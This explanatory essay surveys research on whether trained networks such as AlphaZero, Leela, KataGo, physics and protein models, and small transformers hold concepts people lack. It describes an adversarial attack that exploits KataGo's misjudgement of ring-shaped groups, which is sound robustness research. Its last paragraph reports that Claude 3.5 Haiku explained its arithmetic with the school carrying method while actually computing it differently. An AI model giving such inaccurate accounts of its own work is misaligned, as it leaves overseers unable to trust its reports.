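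The study had only four players, so it is easy to read too much into the result, which Schut and colleagues call a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (how far an average is likely to be off by chance) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Because scores can only change by whole puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts can't be lower than about 0.3. At 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less clearly so.

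A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The players may have improved because an hour with AlphaZero's analysis reminded them to look for slow, counterintuitive moves of any kind. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they look for such moves anyway. With the student networks, they could rule out a general improvement by comparing them with students trained on random AlphaZero positions, but nobody ran a similar comparison with the grandmasters. If another group had studied equally difficult positions that shared no concept and improved as much, there would be little reason to think that anyone had learned the specific concepts.

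We can also infer very little from the players' success rate about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge in M minus H people could learn. The researchers considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in AlphaZero's network activity. Their filters then discarded nearly all of these candidates, and people were tested only on concepts that another network had managed to learn.

Some disagreements with AlphaZero may come from different goals rather than different concepts. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a move that led straight to the draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent chances to go wrong, so in practice AlphaZero's move was the worst of the drawing options. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, which makes all drawing moves equivalent. The grandmaster preferred another move because of a different goal, so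 the preference is not evidence of missing knowledge.

Finally, nobody could state the rule the players had supposedly learned. The researchers admit it may not be clear what the examples of one concept have in common. They tried to clarify this by linking the new concepts to known ones, and found that one of the new concepts was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But their network contained 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar idea isn't very informative. In the terms used earlier, they had identified a direction in AlphaZero's activity without fully interpreting it.

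The players may have learned something even without a rule, since chess players normally learn patterns from examples and can recognize a promising sacrifice without being able to define one. But without a rule, it is hard to tell whether a player has acquired AlphaZero's concept or a human approximation that gives the same answer in a few puzzles. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed further details of the plan, then got a puzzle on the same concept wrong after the lesson.

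The study gives fairly good evidence that AlphaZero finds plans that the world's best players overlook, and some evidence that these players can get better at finding such plans. The evidence that each plan depends on a distinct new concept is weaker. The researchers think AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in new ways, or applies them where people wouldn't think to. Under Pierucci and colleagues' stricter definition, most of this would already be within human reach.

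### Future moves inside Leela

A world model of chess should also represent how the board will look after future moves. McGrath and colleagues saw a hint of this in AlphaZero. When their probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, White could always capture Black's queen in an exchange already under way. The network seemed to account for the coming capture.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied the network alone, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The 2024 study used a version that receives only the current position, not the moves that led to it, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains.

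The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a smaller version of it could not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before choosing its first move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one's. They then ran the strong network on the original position, but replaced its activity for one square at one layer with the activity from the altered position. If its choice changed, the activity for that square must have held information the choice depended on.

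The square where White's *second* move would land turned out to be unusually important in the middle layers. At layer 10, disturbing it reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, the most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect that would turn 50% into about 37%. (This comparison leaves out the square that the researchers had altered and the one where the first move lands, since both should obviously matter.)

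Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

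These results show that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, not that it always does. An unusually large share of the puzzles contain sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without sacrifices. Human players also look ahead, so this part of Leela's model is familiar to us, even though it was hard for the researchers to find.

Even if we find look-ahead inside the network, we may not be able to predict its moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies the same network and argues that its learned preferences for certain moves override look-ahead. If so, the network could work out a winning line and still choose a move that merely resembles good moves from its training.

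### Perfect play without a summary

Endgame tablebases were an earlier example of knowledge too large to hold in mind. A computer builds one by working backwards from every checkmate position with a given set of pieces. It finds every position where a player can force one of those checkmates in one move, then in two moves, and so on. Once it finds no new wins, the remaining positions are draws. A player who looks up the position after each possible move can play perfectly.

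The tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that one set took five months to generate. In 2012, seven-piece tables revealed a forced checkmate that takes 549 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Marc Bourzutschky, who has explored part of the eight-piece endings, later found a win that takes 584 moves. That figure counts moves only until checkmate or a won seven-piece ending, so checkmate may take even longer. Longer wins may exist, since nobody has computed all the eight-piece endings.

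Players normally rely on rules of thumb in complicated endings, such as putting a rook behind a pawn that is about to promote. No such rules are known for a win that takes 549 moves. A grandmaster can use a table of solved positions to confirm that White's 200th move is correct, but the table shows only that the move shortens the distance to checkmate from 350 moves to 349.

Lichess' *Op1* announced a public version of part of the eight-piece table, covering many of the positions likely to arise in real games. Even this part takes up 63 tebibytes, which would take a person about 2.2 million years to read at one byte per second.

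Each entry in the tablebase records only where the pieces stand and who wins, so nothing in it is beyond human concepts. Some of these endings may also follow short rules that nobody has found. Because a tablebase is a list and not a trained network, it can't show what networks represent, but it does show that a game with simple rules may contain truths that nobody knows how to summarize. A network that played such endings perfectly might have learned a useful summary, or it might have stored something nearly as unwieldy as the table.

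### A judgement that KataGo lacked

Superhuman players can also lack concepts that people have. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player loses a connected group of stones if the opponent fills every empty point next to it. Beginners soon learn to watch for groups in danger of being surrounded.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save, and loses the whole ring.

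The attack still worked even when KataGo's search made up to ten million visits to possible positions before each move. The fault therefore seems to lie in how its network evaluates ring-shaped groups, since that evaluation guides the search. People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out unaided and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

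KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The lead developer then added positions from that attack as well, but another newly trained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply. Both win rates are lower than the original attack's, so the extra training helped but did not remove the weakness.

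The newer attacks use rings of different sizes with different arrangements of stones inside. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, these differences have little effect on the best way to play, and people can easily handle all the positions. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the particular shapes in its training without learning the general judgement that people apply to all the positions.

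This gap belongs to H minus M, the knowledge that people have and the machine lacks, and KataGo's results against human opponents did not reveal it. Anyone who watched it beat professionals would reasonably have assumed that it could tell when a group was surrounded. A probe for "this group is safe" might have supported the same assumption, because it could score very well on ordinary games, where large rings almost never appear.

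## Physics and chemistry: which variables trained networks use

*Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes understanding in physics as finding the right variables, models and questions. For much of physics, people already have variables that work extremely well. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity (how fast the angle changes), for example, are enough to predict the rest of its swing. When a network learns to predict a physical system from raw data, researchers can therefore compare the quantities inside it with the textbook variables.

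### Two force laws and one orbit

Good predictions don't show whether a network has learned the true physical law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a fixed centre. The pull on it could weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, as a spring's pull does. If, in suitable units, both laws give an inward acceleration of 1 at distance 1, and the object starts there with a sideways speed of 1, it follows the same circle with the same timing under both. Even an endless, perfect recording of the orbit couldn't show which law produced it.

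Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 would distinguish the two laws, which repeating the circular orbit could never do. Gravity gives the object an initial acceleration of 1/4, and the spring law gives it 2. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by about 0.138. With an instrument whose typical error is 0.1, a single reading would be closer to the wrong law's prediction about a quarter of the time, and the average of ten readings would be only about 1.5% of the time.

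When a network predicts its data well, we can't tell from those predictions alone which of three things it has learned. It may have learned a correct but unfamiliar model, with quantities that physicists have never used. It may have learned a familiar model in unfamiliar coordinates, so some formula converts its variables into the textbook's and back. Or it may have learned no coherent model, only a collection of shortcuts that work on data like its training data.

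Unfamiliar coordinates are easy to produce. For small swings, and in suitable units, a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω obey

θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −θ

where the dot means "rate of change of". Suppose a network stores *u* = θ + ω and *v* = θ − ω instead. These obey *u̇* = −*v* and *v̇* = *u*, which is just as simple, and anyone can recover the angle as (*u* + *v*)/2. But if the network stores *p* = θ + ω³ and *q* = ω, the same pendulum obeys

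*ṗ* = *q* − 3*q*²(*p* − *q*³) and *q̇* = *q*³ − *p*

Few physicists would recognize this as a pendulum, although it contains no information that the textbook version lacks.

### Variables learned from raw data

Iten, Metger and colleagues introduced SciNet, an early attempt to let a network form its own variables, in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018). As *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) explains, SciNet has an encoder that compresses experimental observations into a few numbers and a decoder that uses those numbers to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. The decoder cannot go back to the observations, so the numbers must contain everything that the question requires.

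In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict later ones. The numbers it stored were simple combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. This is Copernicus's model of the solar system in slightly different coordinates. Li, Gu and Wu extended SciNet to also learn an equation for how the stored numbers change, in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024). They report that the extended network recovered Newton's law of gravity and parts of quantum mechanics from simulated experiments.

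People had already reduced the night sky to a pair of angles for these networks, and that reduction is a good part of the work of building a theory.

Chen, Huang and colleagues started from raw video instead, in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021). One of their systems was a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. They trained a network to predict upcoming frames, used it to estimate how many independent variables the motion requires, and then compressed the network's internal description to that many. Their estimate for the double pendulum was four. *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (2022) lists the same number in the standard description, two angles and two angular velocities. They estimated six for an elastic double pendulum, which makes sense because the stretchy arm's length and its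 rate of change add two more.

The variables themselves were harder to recognize. Two of the four loosely resembled the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the others to velocities, energies or any combination they tried.

Those two variables are much more likely to be unfamiliar coordinates for known physics than signs of physics unknown to humans. The textbook's four variables fully determine the pendulum's motion. If the network's four do too, each set determines the other, so a conversion between them must exist, even though nobody has written it down.

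Later work supports this reading. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that variables learned in this way form a highly disorganized space when nothing in training discourages it. When the researchers required the variables to change smoothly over time, the same systems produced much tidier paths. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) describes a method that used videos of a real pendulum to recover both the number of variables and the shape of the space they form. That space should be a cylinder, because the angle returns to its starting value after a full turn and the velocity doesn't.

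Training a network only to predict doesn't favor convenient coordinates, but researchers can get more readable ones by also training for readability. This is encouraging, though all of these tests used systems whose variables people already knew.

### Planets and the inductive-bias test

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a familiar model in a network that nobody had designed to be readable. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. Its predictions were excellent. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming each planet stays where it is.

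Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton's mechanics explained the ellipses in terms of masses and forces, and applied to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did.

Their test looks at the network's inductive bias, which is the kind of pattern it falls back on when it has only a few examples to learn from. A physicist who saw a few values of some unknown property of a planet would probably guess that it depends on mass, position and velocity. If a network has learned Newton's mechanics, it should generalize in a similar way. For orbits, the test works as follows:

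1. The researchers choose a world model to test for. Here its state consists of six numbers, for the relative position, relative velocity and masses of a planet and its star.
2. They create 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. In each dataset, the correct output is a different weighted sum of the six numbers.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they continue its training briefly on the new task.
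4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same set of new orbits.
5. For each pair of orbits, the researchers measure how similar the copies' predictions are. They compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly.

The test is whether orbits in nearly the same state get similar predictions and orbits in different states usually don't. Individual predictions don't have to be correct, because 100 examples may not determine the answer. The transformer did badly on both counts, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

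For a board game, where two states are either identical or not, the test reduces to two scores. Write φ(*x*) for the board that a list of moves *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) for the yes-or-no prediction of a fine-tuned copy. Then

respecting state = Pr[ *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x′*) ] when φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*)

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[ *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x′*) ] when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x′*)

Vafa and colleagues measure how well a model respects state and how well it distinguishes state, rescaling both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello did not improve either score.

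The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. This suggests that it relied on the set of legal moves, which is a coarser variable than the board itself but is all that its original task required.

That is surprising because probes can read almost the whole board from networks of this kind. In the same study, however, training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% when the new task was to say which colour had more discs. A network can therefore get a poor inductive-bias score and still have learned a good deal about the board.

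### Five laws of gravity

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² times a constant, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law the network's predictions implied. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems.

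| Sample | Implied law (force is proportional to) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of these laws don't include distance. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on an oracle that received the true state, so the search wasn't the problem. An easier version of the test, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system, also produced a nonsensical law.

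The table is good evidence that the network's predictions follow no simple law, but much weaker evidence that the network switches between laws. Vafa and colleagues may therefore go too far in concluding that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so it computed a single function. If that function is messy, a search for short formulas will fit different accidental patterns in each sample.

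Three large language models from mid-2025 were also tested on a small version of the task. Each model received the full orbits of five planets, with the correct force at 10 of the 450 points on each orbit, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. Newton's law had no doubt appeared many times in their training data, but most of their answers were poor. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so part of the difficulty was recognizing which law to apply.

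### Two replies from 2026

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The network therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read positions from the original network's symbols, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space would struggle to compute distances, let alone forces.

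They then trained transformers on ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. These networks predicted orbits well. What they represented depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | Probe fit for forces (*R*²) | Probe fit for the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

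An *R*² of 1 is a perfect fit. Given two positions, the network seems to compute forces, as Newton did. Given 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler did.

Kepler's variables and Newton's describe the same orbits. In the units of these simulations, the distance *r* and speed *v* of a planet give the half-length *a* of its ellipse through

1/*a* = 2/*r* − *v*²

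For example, a planet at distance 1 with *v*² = 1.5 moves on an ellipse with *a* = 2. The network with 100 positions therefore had a familiar model in different coordinates. A researcher who probed it only for forces might have concluded that it had learned no physics.

The two models can give different predictions outside the training data. If a second star enters the system, the planet no longer follows a fixed ellipse, but Newton's law still applies to each pair of bodies. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a force-based network could generalise to truly new situations. Within the training data, though, the ellipse-based network predicted better, because a fit to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour the less general model.

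This doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' own network was fitting ellipses, since the new simulations were simpler, with a single planet and a star whose mass never changed. The evidence also comes from probes, not interventions. Probes fit at about 0.9 even for variables that a network supposedly doesn't use, so the argument depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.999.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes the network and so may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. They propose leaving the network unchanged, fitting only a linear probe, and testing the probe on simulations with settings outside the training range. In the most successful tests, the probe's readings correlated with the true quantities at above 0.90, though the best correlation in a simulation of turbulent gas was 0.83. After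 fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05.

In a repeat of the orbit experiment, the fine-tuned network discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as distance and speed, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the strange laws in the table above, three of which contain only a mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The networks had not learned to predict a simulated supernova well, and without fine-tuning they contained little usable information about the explosion's energy. Fine-tuned versions still appeared to estimate the energy accurately, presumably because they learned to do so during the test.

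These objections are strong, but a successful probe doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues. It shows that the information is present in the network, whereas the inductive-bias test measures whether the network uses that information when given a new task. A student who can recite Newton's law but never thinks to apply it would pass the probe and fail the inductive-bias test. That failure still matters to people who want to know how a system will behave in new circumstances. However, the 2025 result no longer looks like good evidence that the network had learned no physics at all.

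### Fluids and weather

Larger networks now learn many kinds of physics at once. Walrus has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on simulations of 19 physical scenarios, from exploding stars to sound waves. *Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) points out that such networks are a better test of whether networks share our concepts than language models, which learn from text full of human concepts. A network trained on grids of pressures and velocities, which contain no words, is less likely to end up with our concepts.

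Fear and colleagues looked for a few of those concepts in Walrus. To find a direction for vortices, they averaged the network's internal activity over simulated flows with vortices, did the same for smooth flows, and subtracted one average from the other. Subtracting this direction from the network's activity while Walrus was running made vortices disappear from the predicted flow, and adding it produced well-formed vortices in a flow that would otherwise have stayed smooth. Similar directions made fluids mix more or less, or made a vortex form earlier or later. They also report that directions from one physical system can steer simulations of others.

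These interventions are good evidence that Walrus uses something like our concepts, but they don't show that the altered flows obey the laws of physics. Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus introduces a small, physically valid disturbance and then simulates its growth correctly, or just makes the output look more like a vortex.

In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) started from the network's own features instead of a human concept, and their results were much less clear. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of Walrus's middle layers and obtained 22,528 features. Then, in simulations of layers of fluid sliding past each other, they looked for features that tracked enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling overall.

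The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But 6–10% of all features, over a thousand, passed the threshold for significance, when about 1% should have by chance. With so many features passing for one quantity, a high correlation is weak evidence of what any of them represents. The threshold may also have been too low. The researchers set it by shuffling the order of the time steps, which removes any steady trend, so a feature that merely grew or faded during the simulation could pass.

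Early on, some features picked out the same regions in different simulations, such as the channels between layers of fluid. As the flow developed, most of these patterns broke up or moved unpredictably. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no stable match with the physical quantities they tried, but they do not conclude that Walrus models fluids in a way alien to humans. The sparse autoencoder may have split the network's activity badly, or one layer of the network may not be enough to examine. Walrus also makes systematic errors, such as producing too much fine detail in the example they examined most closely, so part of what it computes may be wrong.

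The two Walrus studies are compatible because they examined different depths of the network. Fear and colleagues intervened at the last of its 40 blocks, just before the output, where we might expect quantities close to the visible flow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked halfway through the network.

Sparse autoencoders sometimes give clear results in physics. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), MacMillan and Ouellette applied one to GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather, and reported features that correspond to interpretable physical phenomena.

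### Detectors designed by machine

A machine can also produce unfamiliar physics without using an unfamiliar model. Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny stretches of space by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves along perpendicular arms several kilometres long, and comparing them when they return. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better layouts. This search is normally very difficult because each mirror or laser must be either included or left out. The researchers instead started from a large general-purpose layout with adjustable settings, so the program could improve a design gradually. The search produced 50 designs that outperformed existing plans in simulation.

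To understand a design, the researchers removed parts that did not affect its sensitivity until only the essential ones remained. They could then often relate these to known physical effects. They report that some designs contained ideas, or generalizations of known ideas, that no human researcher had explored. They published all 50 designs in a public "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo" so that other physicists could study them, which suggests that they expected more to be found. Smidt notes that the designs still face major cost and engineering obstacles.

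Here the world model was a simulator that people had written using standard optics and quantum mechanics, so a physicist could name every variable in a finished design. People didn't know why a particular arrangement worked, but they could find out by pruning it because they already understood its parts. With a trained network, researchers first have to work out what the parts are.

### Proteins and molecules

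Chemistry and biology are more promising places to look for unfamiliar models, because their textbooks are less complete. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence far better than earlier methods did. A protein usually settles into a low-energy shape, and AlphaFold could have learned to approximate that energy, which is very hard to compute directly. But it also receives the sequences of related proteins from other species. Amino acids that touch each other tend to change together during evolution, so these sequences contain evidence of which ones touch. AlphaFold might therefore predict shapes well without having learned any physics.

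Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) tested whether AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein, some accurate and some not, without the related sequences it normally receives. AlphaFold's confidence in its output was a good guide to which candidates were accurate, much as a calculation of their energy would be. They suggest that AlphaFold has learned such a function and needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search.

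Newer programs, which also predict where a small molecule (a ligand) attaches to a protein, did less well in tests. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the binding sites of proteins so that the ligand should no longer attach, for example by removing the amino acids that hold it in place or by filling the pocket with bulky ones. The programs often put the ligand in the old site anyway. They seem to have learned where such molecules usually go in proteins of that kind, and to have given too little weight to the forces that hold them there.

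Both findings could be right. A network may have a reasonable model of how proteins fold but only a set of shortcuts for how ligands attach to them, especially since it has far fewer examples of attachment to learn from. The question of whether such a system "understands chemistry" therefore probably has no single answer.

Sparse autoencoders give some idea of how many of a protein network's concepts biologists already know. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) applied them to ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences much as a language model is trained on text. In the best layer, about 2,500 of roughly 10,000 features matched known annotations, such as binding sites and common structural patterns. Far fewer single neurons matched, at most 46 in a layer.

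Some of the remaining three-quarters may be fragments of known patterns, and others may be products of the method, so they can't all be assumed to represent undiscovered biology. The databases are also incomplete. In at least one case, a feature responded to a protein that lacked the expected label because the database had mistakenly omitted it. Such a feature shows that a network can apply a familiar concept more consistently than human records do, but it isn't evidence of a new concept.

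If unmatched features were mostly accidents of training, we might expect them to differ between networks. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka et al., 2025) provides some evidence on this. It compares networks trained on molecules, materials and proteins, which receive their data in very different forms, including text, graphs and three-dimensional coordinates. It measures alignment, which is high when two networks agree about which structures are similar. Networks with different designs and training were significantly aligned, and better networks were more aligned, which is consistent with the broader hypothesis that capable models converge.

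This makes it less likely that good networks represent matter in arbitrary ways. But networks can also agree because they share a weakness. On structures very different from their training data, nearly all the networks produced similar representations that contained little information. Agreement among networks also doesn't show that people have the same concepts, since networks could converge on a distinction that no chemist has drawn.

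### Telling the three cases apart

Yuan and Liu prove that, under some technical assumptions, it is possible to recover a physical law from experiments if and only if, for every pair of candidate laws, at least one available experiment gives different results. This holds for any method of learning, so a larger network or longer training can't make up for an experiment that nobody has run.

The experiments can be very expensive. Suppose we assume only that the law is reasonably smooth, and can prepare the system in any state and take noisy readings of what it does. In the worst case, the cost of reaching a squared error of ε then grows in proportion to

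ε^(−(*d* + 4)/2)

where *d* is the number of variables. With four variables, as in a planar orbit or a double pendulum, halving the squared error costs 16 times as much. With 20 variables it costs about 4,000 times as much. Physicists avoid most of this cost by assuming that the law has a simple form, an assumption that may not hold for whatever a network has learned.

The best way to detect that a network lacks a coherent model is to test it in new situations. Examples include the taxi network that failed after a few road closures and the ligand programs. Researchers have to choose these situations carefully, because a network that fits ellipses will fail when a second star appears, but that wouldn't mean it had no model of planets.

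If the predictions hold up, researchers can look for a conversion between the network's variables and the textbook's that works in both directions and on new data. If they can compute a pendulum's angle from the network's variables, then the network contains the angle, but it may also contain something the textbook lacks. If they can also compute the network's variables from the textbook's, then it contains nothing extra, and its model is a familiar one in different coordinates.

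A network with an unfamiliar but correct model would fail this test but keep predicting well in new situations, and some of its variables would improve on the best predictions that people could make with their own. Neither the pendulum networks nor the orbit networks could have shown such an improvement, because textbook variables already predict those systems almost perfectly. Turbulence and proteins leave more room for improvement. But researchers also have the fewest reliable variables to compare a network with for these systems, so a real discovery would at first be hard to distinguish from the unclear features inside Walrus.

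## Logic and mathematics: unfamiliar algorithms and proofs that nobody follows

When a network uses unfamiliar variables to predict a physical system, researchers often can't tell whether those variables are right. Correctness is easier to judge in mathematics, because an answer is either correct or not, and a computer can check a proof step by step. Researchers can therefore study both networks that get correct answers by methods nobody taught them and correct proofs that nobody has managed to follow.

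### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours and then worked out how it got its answers. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn even their order.

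It turned each number into an angle. On the seven-hour clock, one hour is 360/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Together they make 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the cosine and sine of each, which give the number's position on the circle, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

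cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 5 + 4, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. A cosine peaks at 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer scores highest.

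| Possible answer | Score from one circle | Score from two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

The last column adds a second circle on which each hour covers twice the angle. This increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 hours and a single circle, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a tiny error could lead the network to choose the wrong one. The trained network used five circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five from its activity, it did no better than chance. Removing everything else instead slightly improved its performance.

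### The pizza method

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the "clock" and describes a second method for the same task, the "pizza", which some networks learned from the same data after small changes to their design.

A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers to get their midpoint. All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to recognize the line to find the total. The lines for different totals divide the circle like a sliced pizza. On the seven-hour clock, 5 + 4, 3 + 6 and 0 + 2 all give 2, and their midpoints lie on the line at 51.4°.

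Researchers can tell the two methods apart by comparing how well a network handles different sums. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 of the way from the centre to the edge, but the midpoint of 3 and 6 is only 0.22. A pizza network therefore gets a much weaker signal for 3 + 6 and has to rely on its other circles, whereas a clock network handles both sums equally well. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several methods in parallel, and some that used more complicated procedures.

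McCracken and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that clock and pizza networks both implement versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. So whether two networks use the same algorithm may depend on how much detail the description includes.

### Recognizing the mathematics

The first network added whole numbers using trigonometry, which nobody had taught it. Few people would think of this method, and it looked alien, but a page of school mathematics describes it completely.

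Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognized Fourier structure (the description of patterns as sums of waves). If the network had used mathematics that nobody had developed, the same measurements might have looked like noise. Modular addition was also an easy case, because mathematicians have long known that waves are well suited to describing anything that wraps around.

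Researchers have already disagreed about how networks solve slightly harder tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied networks that combine rearrangements of a few objects, and explained their method through matrices that represent the rearrangements. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) examined networks trained on the rearrangements of five objects and concluded that they used a different method, based on dividing the rearrangements into families. Both explanations use standard university algebra, and there are only 120 ways to arrange five objects. Since experts disagreed about networks this small, we should expect much more trouble with large ones.

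### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models also learn methods of their own. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total roughly, while another computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

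When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, and learned to add separately. (Whether models' reports match their computations in general is a larger question.)

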